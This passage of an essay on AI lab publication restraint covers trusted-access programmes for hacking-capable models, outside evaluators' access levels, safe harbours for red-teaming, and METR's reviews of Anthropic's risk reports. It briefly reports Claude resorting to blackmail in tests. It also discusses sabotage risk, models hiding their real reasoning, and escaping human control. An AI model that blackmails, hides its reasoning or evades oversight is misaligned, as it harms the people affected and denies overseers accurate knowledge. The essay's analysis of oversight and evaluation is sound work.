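However, firms reveal more bad news than Dye's model predicts. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for keeping quiet. AI companies also sometimes disclose bad news about themselves. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, which brought the company a lot of bad press. So the model describes an incentive to withhold bad news, but companies can resist it.

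### Proving the hazard

Bertomeu and colleagues assume that a firm cannot reveal its cost of disclosure separately from its news. An outside reviewer could change that by examining a withheld result and certifying that it is hazardous, without revealing it. Outsiders would then see no innocent explanation for silence without a certificate. The reasoning about the students would apply again, and the lab would publish every safe result. In the example, the share withheld would fall from 20% to 4%. The lab would also benefit when it had a hazardous result, because outsiders would value a certified silence at 0.5 instead of 0.17.

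The reviewer doesn't need to be perfect. Suppose she certifies every hazardous result but also, by mistake, one in twenty of the safe results that the lab would like to hide. Hazardous results then make up about 45% of those that could get a certificate (0.04 out of 0.04 + 0.048). Replacing *q* with 0.45 in the formula gives a cut-off of about 0.40. The lab would then hide for convenience just under 2% of its results (0.048 × 0.40), compared with 16% without a reviewer.

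However, this works only if the reviewer knows which results exist. Otherwise, a lab with an embarrassing finding could say it never ran the test, which is the excuse in Dye's original model. A reviewer who sees only what the lab submits can't rule that out, so she would need access to its experiment records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses evaluators who work inside a lab. They could give the lab a limited time to request redactions while keeping editorial control of their report. Such evaluators would be well placed to certify hazards if they could also say publicly whether each redaction was justified.

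Punishing companies for silence may work less well than letting them prove they have a good reason for it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages to buyers for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of getting caught, made the seller disclose less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. A fine paid to the government would not have that effect.

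### Judging motive from conduct

Without a certificate, outsiders have to infer a company's motive from what it does. One sign is whether the company accepts the restriction itself. When Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with AI research, its own staff kept using the model. Isomorphic likewise kept testing new drug molecules while the AlphaFold server refused them from everyone else. But this test is fair only if the company's own use adds to the danger. Speeding up AI research may be dangerous whoever does it, but a lab that withholds an attack method from criminals can safely keep studying it.

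What a company publishes can also help show whether its safety reasons are real. If it withholds one result as hazardous but announces another that is just as hazardous and makes the company look good, the hazard is probably not the real reason for withholding the first. When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could turn software flaws into working attacks, it gained good publicity and told attackers that this was possible, which Howard had argued in 2019 is often the hardest thing to establish. But Anthropic also warned the people who maintain the software, so the announcement does not show that its reasons for withholding the details were false. Such comparisons are difficult anyway, because outsiders rarely hear about the results a company has withheld unless someone leaves and talks about them.

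A third sign is whether a company keeps its restrictions after others have caught up. A company that withheld something only for safety should then release it, but doing so is weak evidence of a safety motive because a trade secret loses its value at the same moment. OpenAI's release of the full GPT-2 after students had published a copy fits either motive. A restriction that remains after the danger has passed is better evidence of the motive. When DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code, Ligo Biosciences already had a version without restrictions, according to BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source*. DeepMind still barred commercial use and gave the weights only to academics who asked, as Human Progress reports. Checking who wants the weights could be a sensible precaution against misuse, but the ban on commercial use protects Isomorphic's business whether or not the model is dangerous.

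### When both reasons are real

Defenders of restraint can reply that a hazard can be real even when the motive for secrecy is mixed. Companies that sell burglar alarms profit from the fear of burglary, but burglary is still a real risk. Likewise, if publishing a method would help someone release a virus, that danger exists even if the company keeps the method secret mainly for profit. Commercial interest can even make restraint more dependable, because a company that gains from keeping a secret is less likely to reveal it.

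A company's motives may also change as its models do. In 2024 DeepMind had mainly commercial reasons for withholding AlphaFold 3's code. By 2026 it was giving trusted governments, researchers and biosecurity partners access to some models and agents that it did not offer to the public, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. Critics who dismissed all of DeepMind's later safety warnings because of AlphaFold 3 would eventually dismiss a true one.

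This reply is correct, and it means that motive should count for little wherever outsiders can examine the hazard directly. Motive matters mostly when they can't, because they then rely heavily on the company's word, and a company that profits from secrecy is a less reliable source. But even a real hazard justifies withholding only the material that creates it. OpenAI might have defended its silence about GPT-4's training method on those grounds, but it would have been much harder to explain how a general description of the training data could help anyone do harm.

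## Does trusted access answer the objection?

A lab with a good reason to keep a model from the public can still let approved people use it on conditions, an arrangement called trusted access. Applicants tell the lab who they are and what they want to do, and the lab checks their answers and decides whether to approve them. Approved users accept terms of use, and the lab monitors what they do and can cut them off if they break the terms. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI distributed their strongest hacking models this way.

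### Lending the tool without the file

OpenAI had offered GPT-3 on roughly these lines since 2020. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named the approach and gave it a theory. He argued that partial disclosure works badly for technology because it cannot limit people to good uses. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would write offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to write anything. Users either could not use the model or found replacement code online and could use it for anything.

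If the model stays on the lab's computers, people can use it without holding a copy. The lab can set different rules for different users, refuse certain requests, watch for abuse and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. It can do little of this once it has given out copies of the model. The lab also has to stop users from altering or copying the model, or they could get around these controls.

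Trusted access may preserve most of the research value, because most people want a model for what it produces and lose little by using it remotely. Shevlane thought that outsiders could study a model's internals remotely too. A researcher could send the lab an analysis program, and the lab would run it on the model and return the results. Or the lab could open more of the model to researchers who promised not to share anything that would help someone copy it. He left open how much they could safely see. The later experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho suggest that limited access may provide much of the value, since their lie detector got most of the benefit from a single internal layer.

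### Project Glasswing

Anthropic took this approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at attacking software to release. Its access programme, Project Glasswing, began with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It charged $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, but promised up to $100 million in free usage. The full amount would cover about five million runs at the roughly $20 per run that Anthropic spent when it searched one operating system for flaws. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

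On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

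This is a sensible way to choose if places are scarce, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who runs it. But Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at best around one for every thousand that would need the tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to get in.

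At first, members had to keep what they found inside the programme. Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets (Quartz, 2026). The restriction protected members, but a small company running the same vulnerable software could not learn from their work. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, made this complaint in a letter to Anthropic on 18 May. By then Anthropic had begun telling partners that they could generally reveal their membership and share findings, tools and code as they saw fit, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026).

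Glasswing has also drawn an antitrust objection. Several launch partners are among the largest companies in the world, and some compete with one another. In ProMarket's *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the 'AI Avengers'*, Madhavi Singh warned that such an exclusive group could break antitrust law, and called on regulators to make sure it did not become a front for a cartel.

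### From invitation to application

Since then, access has become cheaper and easier to apply for. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's. Security teams can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the company's Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a passport or similar document and sometimes a live selfie. Red Team Access also lets users write working attacks and test defences by attacking them. Only organisations can apply, with at most 75 users each. A small testing firm may need to have been in business for a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates and supply a recent report or client reference. Specialized Access, for up to 25 users,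 covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier with the US government.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets a target of two days for decisions on the lowest tier and two weeks for the next, though high demand was delaying decisions on the second. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, but the instructions mention no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic keeps users' data by default to look for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

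OpenAI started its equivalent programme in February 2026 and let in more people sooner. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's growing system of identity checks with access to Mythos Preview, which was then limited to roughly 40 organisations. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red provides models trained for hacking.

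How much trusted access helps a researcher depends on the tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test using requests for advanced attack techniques. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. Individuals can apply only for Blue, so an independent researcher who studies attacks gains almost nothing from approval unless an organisation with Red access takes them on. Red members also need separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

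Money is less of an obstacle than it was. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and Anthropic set up a $35 million fund in August for people who secure open-source software. But OpenAI warns customers that buying its services does not guarantee them access.

Access for biologists has developed more slowly. The public Claude Fable 5 passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic described Fable as not yet usable for professional biology. The company worked with the US government on a separate programme for life scientists, which IntuitionLabs described as invitation-only in September. By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic was taking applications. OpenAI also vets organisations for biological work. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires members to report any suspected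 misuse within 24 hours and allows OpenAI to suspend them without a refund at its sole discretion.

Academics in any field can use Anthropic's plan for scientists, which started with 10,000 places. The head of a laboratory at a university or non-profit institution can register and add colleagues. Standard accounts are free for a year, and accounts with five times the usage cost $15 a month. Anthropic also offers up to $50,000 in credits per project. These offers lower the price of computing but do not give scientists access to the withheld models. When Anthropic announced the plan, it still restricted biologists and chemists to its weaker Opus models.

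| Programme | Who chooses the users | What users may do | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government | Find and repair flaws in important software | Findings, tools and code, generally at their own discretion since May 2026 |
| Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Security work on their own systems and independent bug hunting; work for clients needs separate approval | Flaws in other people's software, through coordinated disclosure and within the programme's rules |
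| Daybreak | OpenAI | Security work on systems they own or have permission to test | OpenAI's overview gives no rule |
| OpenAI's biology programme | OpenAI | The research described in their approved application | The list of approved uses does not mention publication |
| Claude plan for scientists | Anthropic, after checking the head of the laboratory | Ordinary research with publicly available models | The announcement sets no limit |

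Anthropic also lets some customers benefit from Mythos 5 without direct access to it. Since August, business customers have been able to have the model scan their software through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because customers cannot ask for an attack. Shevlane wanted to let people use a model without giving them its file, whereas Claude Security gives them only the model's results. A hospital that only wants its software repaired loses little under this arrangement, but a scientist who wants to know how good the model is learns even less than an ordinary user would.

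### Using a model and examining it

A bank that looks for flaws in its own software is not testing Anthropic's claims about the model. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious, according to Anthropic. This is good evidence that the model is useful, but it does not show how many of the same flaws an older model would have found for the same money. Settling that would require running both models on the same software with the same budget and reporting the failures as well as the successes, which a bank has little reason to do.

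The terms also restrict testing of the model itself. Members may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have permission to test, and OpenAI owns the model, so a member who wanted to attack its safeguards would need a further agreement. Members also cannot retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, because OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* lists fine-tuning as unsupported.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an evaluator would need instead. It treats access to the model, information about it and time as separate needs, because more of one can't fully replace another. An evaluator with the complete training data may still miss a backdoor visible only inside the model, and one with the weights can do little with them in three days. The paper combines access, information and time into three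 levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards and the model's written reasoning | Basic facts about training data and the company's tests, with more on safeguards | At least 20 working days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities and the responses of safety filters | The company's test methods in detail | At least 20 working days | A large jump in ability |
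| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data and the filters' thresholds | More than 20 working days | A release decision that depends on the result |

Even the lowest level requires more than some evaluators have had. In 2025, outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model.

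They expect that with deeper access, evaluators would miss fewer dangerous abilities and, given time to repeat their tests, raise fewer false alarms. Governments and customers would have more reason to believe the results. Labs should want this too, if only because it would help them make better decisions about release.

The first problem with trusted access is security. An evaluator who sees word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Tests of safety filters produce a record of what gets past them, which would be valuable to an attacker. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to commit the crimes the evaluation was meant to test for. An evaluator who works for several labs could also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

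Access also takes up the time of lab staff, who have to set up the safeguards, answer questions and supervise the work, perhaps while the company is trying to meet a release date. If the lab keeps changing the model during the 20 days, the evaluators may not have tested the version it releases.

Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage most of this with methods that banks and drug companies already use with their inspectors, such as accounts that expire, supervised reading rooms and a single staff member who handles the evaluators. Labs can also let evaluators work through a remote connection, so that the weights never leave the building. They conclude that AL2 is clearly achievable. This seems plausible for a few well-chosen evaluators, but the argument rests on comparisons with other industries rather than a trial, and it gets weaker as the number of evaluators grows. If each evaluator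 had a 1% chance of leaking something important in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten evaluators and about 87% with 200, as many as Glasswing had members in June. A lab can therefore reasonably let many more people use a model than examine it, provided it lets some people examine it.

### Testing without an invitation

Much useful testing comes from people whom no lab has invited. To find out whether a model will help with a forbidden task, they have to ask it for that help, which looks like abuse to the company. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that the fear of losing an account or being sued discourages this research. They considered the labs' own access programmes a poor substitute because these admit a narrow range of people and depend on the company's interests.

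They asked AI companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. A company could let universities or other independent bodies vouch for people, or offer a fair appeal to anyone it suspends, so that it isn't left to decide alone who counts as a genuine researcher.

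The promise would cover only people who kept to the rules, so criminals could not gain its protection just by claiming to be researchers. The model would keep all its safeguards, and someone who used an answer to break into a hospital would still be liable for the break-in.

The access programmes of 2026 adopt part of this idea for a different purpose. Approved security researchers get fewer refusals, and Anthropic's programme explicitly covers independent bug hunting and coordinated disclosure. That protects people who use Claude to find flaws in other software, but not people who look for flaws in Claude itself. OpenAI's biology terms are close to the opposite of a safe harbour. The company reserves the right to pursue every legal remedy, and most members must pay any third-party claims that arise from their breaking the terms. That may be reasonable for work that could involve dangerous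 viruses.

Access programmes judge people before they begin, usually by their employer and record. A newcomer with no certificates or institution would have a much better chance under a safe harbour, because researchers would be judged on what they did, by rules they could read beforehand. However, a safe harbour can't help anyone test a model they can't access, so a withheld model still needs an admission process.

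### From publication to admission

Trusted access is most effective against the charge that restraint concentrates knowledge in a few labs. In seven months, Anthropic went from about 50 chosen organisations to open applications at a third of the price, with a route for individuals. Many defenders now have abilities they would lack if the labs had kept their models to themselves. But established organisations still get the most, and using such a model does not teach anyone how to build one.

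Shevlane also answers this charge by arguing that publishing a model would not spread power as widely as people assume. It gives everybody the freedom to use the technology, but no say in how others use it. He compares this to handcuffs, which anyone can buy but which mostly help the police, because only they may arrest people. Likewise, an employee can't simply start using AI to monitor the boss. The argument is persuasive for surveillance, where the powerful are best placed to use the tool. It is less so for finding software flaws, because a volunteer who maintains a small program can use a published model to protect it without anyone's permission.

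Trusted access has so far done much less for outside checking. The programmes select people who will put the model to good use, so they may pass over a good auditor who has no software to defend. Users still learn about the model, and Glasswing's members have been free to describe their experience since May. But they are customers, some of them with free credits, and their reports can't replace tests by people who have the access that Charnock and colleagues describe.

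Trusted access leaves the companies in control and gives them more decisions to make. Withholding a model is a single decision that treats everyone outside the lab alike, but a lab that runs an access programme must also decide whom to admit, which tier to give them and when to withdraw access. It may be selling to the applicant or competing with it. One of OpenAI's criteria is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which could justify almost any decision. Axios observed that the arrangement lets the labs make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them from attackers. The US government now takes part in some of these decisions, but that may not reassure foreign researchers after the June 2026 order that cut off all foreign nationals.

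Under trusted access, labs still act as gatekeepers, now by deciding whom to admit instead of what to publish. This is better in one respect, because a lab can reverse a wrongful refusal later but can't recall a file it has released. However, a refusal is less visible than a decision not to publish. The public knew that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 and could argue about it. When a lab turns down a critic's application, perhaps only the critic knows, and even they can't tell whether security was the reason. Labs could make refusals easier to judge by publishing how many applicants they refuse and why.

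Shevlane expected this problem and did not think that labs had to control access themselves. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, or that one organisation could host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use each model. The lab would still keep its weights secret, but a rejected applicant would no longer have to ask the lab to reconsider.

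## What have outside reviewers been allowed to see and say?

A lab can let an outside reviewer read evidence it withholds from the public and publish a verdict, much as an access programme lets outsiders use a withheld model. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has reviewed such evidence for Anthropic since 2025. Its reviews are the best-documented test of whether outside review can make up for publication restraint. Most of them cover Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the autumn of 2026, METR staff also spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

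### The procedure

The details have changed from one review to the next, but in the basic arrangement, Anthropic writes a full report and marks the passages it wants to remove before publication. METR reads the unredacted version, asks for more evidence and writes a review. Anthropic then checks the review for confidential information before it is published. METR can tell readers whether Anthropic removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depend on the removed material.

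Suppose a company blacks out ten passages. Without a reviewer, nobody outside can tell whether they contain engineering details or a result that undermines the argument. A reviewer who has read them can report which ones affected her conclusions while revealing very little to competitors. If none did, readers can judge the argument from the public text. If three did, readers know where they are relying on her.

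METR's staff also accept limits on what they say elsewhere. METR tells them in its confidentiality policy not to comment on labs based on non-public information, and warns that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal information. Someone who has read the full evidence therefore can't clear up a misunderstanding about it in an interview, so readers have only the published review to rely on.

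### The early reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first full trial of the procedure. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 acting on its own in ways that led to a catastrophe was very low. METR began work on 20 August and reviewed successive drafts until late October.

Anthropic asked METR to comment on the report's redactions as well as its argument. METR considered how much the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons for them were good, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found that the redactions were small and mostly covered details of how Anthropic trained its models and how one generation differed from the next. METR agreed that the redacted material fell under Anthropic's two stated reasons,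 the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. It judged that publishing the material would have done little for safety or transparency and might have done harm.

METR's verdict depended on only a few of the redactions. These covered how much more computing power Anthropic had effectively used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's request, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power and some details of how the two Opus models differed. But METR could not directly check the estimate, so readers who trusted METR on that point were also trusting Anthropic.

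METR's questions uncovered a mistake by Anthropic. METR had sent a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes out before answering. Such pressure could teach a model to keep its real reasons out of that text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to ask the same questions of employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but by the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could publish the checklist but not Anthropic's answers.

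METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. The corrected answer came out because Anthropic went back and looked. A company that wanted to mislead METR could have repeated its first answer, and METR would have had little to check it against.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's report. Anthropic then revised the report, and the published review lists three significant and nine minor ones. The exchange improved the report, but it also meant that readers got a detailed critique only of the revised version.

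METR dealt with this in its next reviews by publishing two versions of each. In March 2026 it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, once as Anthropic had sent it on 11 February and once as revised on 3 March, and recommended that people read the first review. METR (2026) again received passages that were withheld from the public. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. Its confidence came partly from something anyone could observe, since METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

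In May METR was much more critical. It did not think Anthropic's February 2026 risk report adequately supported the claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. One of the main pieces of evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one, a mistake that readers of the published summary had no obvious way to find.

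METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the model's months in public use suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such work. METR may have agreed with Anthropic because the conclusion was right, though a sceptic might complain that METR always ends up agreeing with the company. METR also told readers plainly that Anthropic had not shown the conclusion to be right.

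The May review also exposed a gap in the procedure. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had not asked for comment on any specific redactions in this report. Yet the report relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see, including the survey, internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Reviewers may comment on passages a company blacks out, but the company may avoid such comment by summarising its evidence in a sentence and leaving out the rest.

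Access has also varied. In October 2026, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

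### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

By then METR was working on a more ambitious project, measuring for itself how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. The February and August reports had both dealt partly with automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying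 that the team also saw figures for each main stage of training, scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear measure of success. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes this as the view of most of the METR staff involved, so it was apparently not unanimous.

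Part of the evidence is public. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations, either that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Readers can debate these explanations because METR published the figures.

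METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and explained that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

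METR had not faced redactions on this scale before its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies. It wrote in the report that, apart from noted exceptions, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. But Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so the public got the conclusion without most of the reasoning. Whether progress will speed up further probably matters more to a government than the headline question of whether it doubled last year.

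Anthropic had given much the same reason in June for limiting Fable 5's help with AI research. The reason applies to a detailed account of how Claude speeds up that research, but less well to measurements of the speedup. A rival who saw how much faster a typical experiment now runs would learn that the gain is possible, but not how to get it.

### The August risk report

METR's stay also let it compare what Anthropic had said publicly in August about how much AI was speeding up its research with what the company had written privately. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) said at the time that Anthropic's published report acknowledged that AI was making the work significantly faster, but that the company did not believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Brinsa quotes the key phrase, "not yet by a factor of 2".

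In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that calling the result roughly two would have informed readers better than calling it less than two.

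Anthropic's best guess was below two, so the published wording was not false, but a reader would have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was fairly sure. Anthropic left out its doubt about whether the figure was above or below two. That doubt mattered because Anthropic had used a doubling of its pace as a test of danger when it released Fable 5 in June. The hazard argument doesn't explain the omission well, because rivals could not have trained a better model after learning that Anthropic was unsure whether its speed-up was slightly above or below two. A kinder explanation is that someone shortened a careful paragraph for publication and lost the qualification.

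In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Based on METR's November assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, she thought the company had by then passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

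METR's November finding of doubled progress doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong in August, because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared recent progress with progress in an earlier period. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase, and the rest had other causes.

If the earlier rate of progress was 1, the recent rate was 2, and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without that extra help would have been 1.2, so AI was multiplying it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range, where progress was 1.3 times as fast, and about 2.1 at the top, where it was 3 times as fast. These figures slightly understate AI's whole effect because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period. METR's November estimate is therefore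 compatible with AI speeding up progress by either less or more than a factor of two. What Anthropic wrote in private is better evidence that it had sounded too sure in August.

METR could point this out because it was reviewing the report as part of its longer assessment and had access to the private version and much other internal data. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside ordinary management that helps choose the company's directors, could also have requested an external review, but it had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document. The correction in METR's review came late, nearly twelve weeks after Benzinga's story, and the models had kept improving in the meantime.

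### Taking METR's word

The November assessment gave the public information it probably would not have had otherwise. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models, which METR was able to use, rule this out. The main finding reached general readers the same day, in articles such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

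The assessment also changed some expert opinions. It did not surprise Mowshowitz, but he was struck by how many people it did surprise, including METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration. This counts against the suspicion that METR set out to confirm what it already believed.

METR also contradicted Anthropic publicly. In May it said that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, and in November it said that the company might already have crossed one of its own thresholds. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from both November documents, but METR's disagreement still appeared. If Anthropic had published the August report without any outside reader, the public would have had only "not yet by a factor of 2" to go on.

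The weakness of METR's work is that nobody else can repeat it unless Anthropic gives them access. METR and Anthropic researchers were both unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways. Another team might have looked at the same material and arrived at a figure of 1.4 or 2.5.

Financial auditors also ask the public to take their word, but they check accounts against detailed rules, so an investor knows roughly what a clean audit means. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay from September 2026, Cotra argues that AI has nothing comparable. AI companies don't make standard claims about risk that an outsider can cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra worries that people are talking about auditing before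 there is anything definite to audit against. If so, a reviewer's verdict is mostly expert judgement, and experts improve their judgement by letting others see the evidence and object.

This point is stronger than the complaint that METR might be biased, because it would apply even to a perfectly impartial reviewer. Some critics also make the bias complaint. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, partly because of its social ties to AI companies.

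Readers have to trust METR more on some claims than on others. They can partly check its index estimate against published scores. They have to take its word that Anthropic miscounted a survey response or wrote a particular sentence in private, but these are plain factual claims that Anthropic could deny, and would have every reason to deny if they were false. Readers depend on METR much more, and the redactions hurt most, when it weighs hidden evidence and concludes that progress has doubled.

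### Should lawmakers see the rest?

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full assessment, including the parts it had removed. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote for the company that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, which White called a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

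Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that there was a case for leaving commercially sensitive material out of the public report, but saw no reason why a parliamentary committee could not read it privately. Both of Anthropic's reasons concern what rivals would learn, and rivals would not receive a confidential copy. Byrne also thought the refusal reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

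Anthropic could reply that each new reader makes a leak more likely. METR limits sensitive material to the people working on it, runs background checks on the staff it hires and uses code names for unreleased models. A committee may have no similar safeguards, and agreeing to this request would make it hard for Anthropic to refuse other parliaments. These concerns justify setting conditions, such as letting members read the report in a supervised room, more than refusing altogether.

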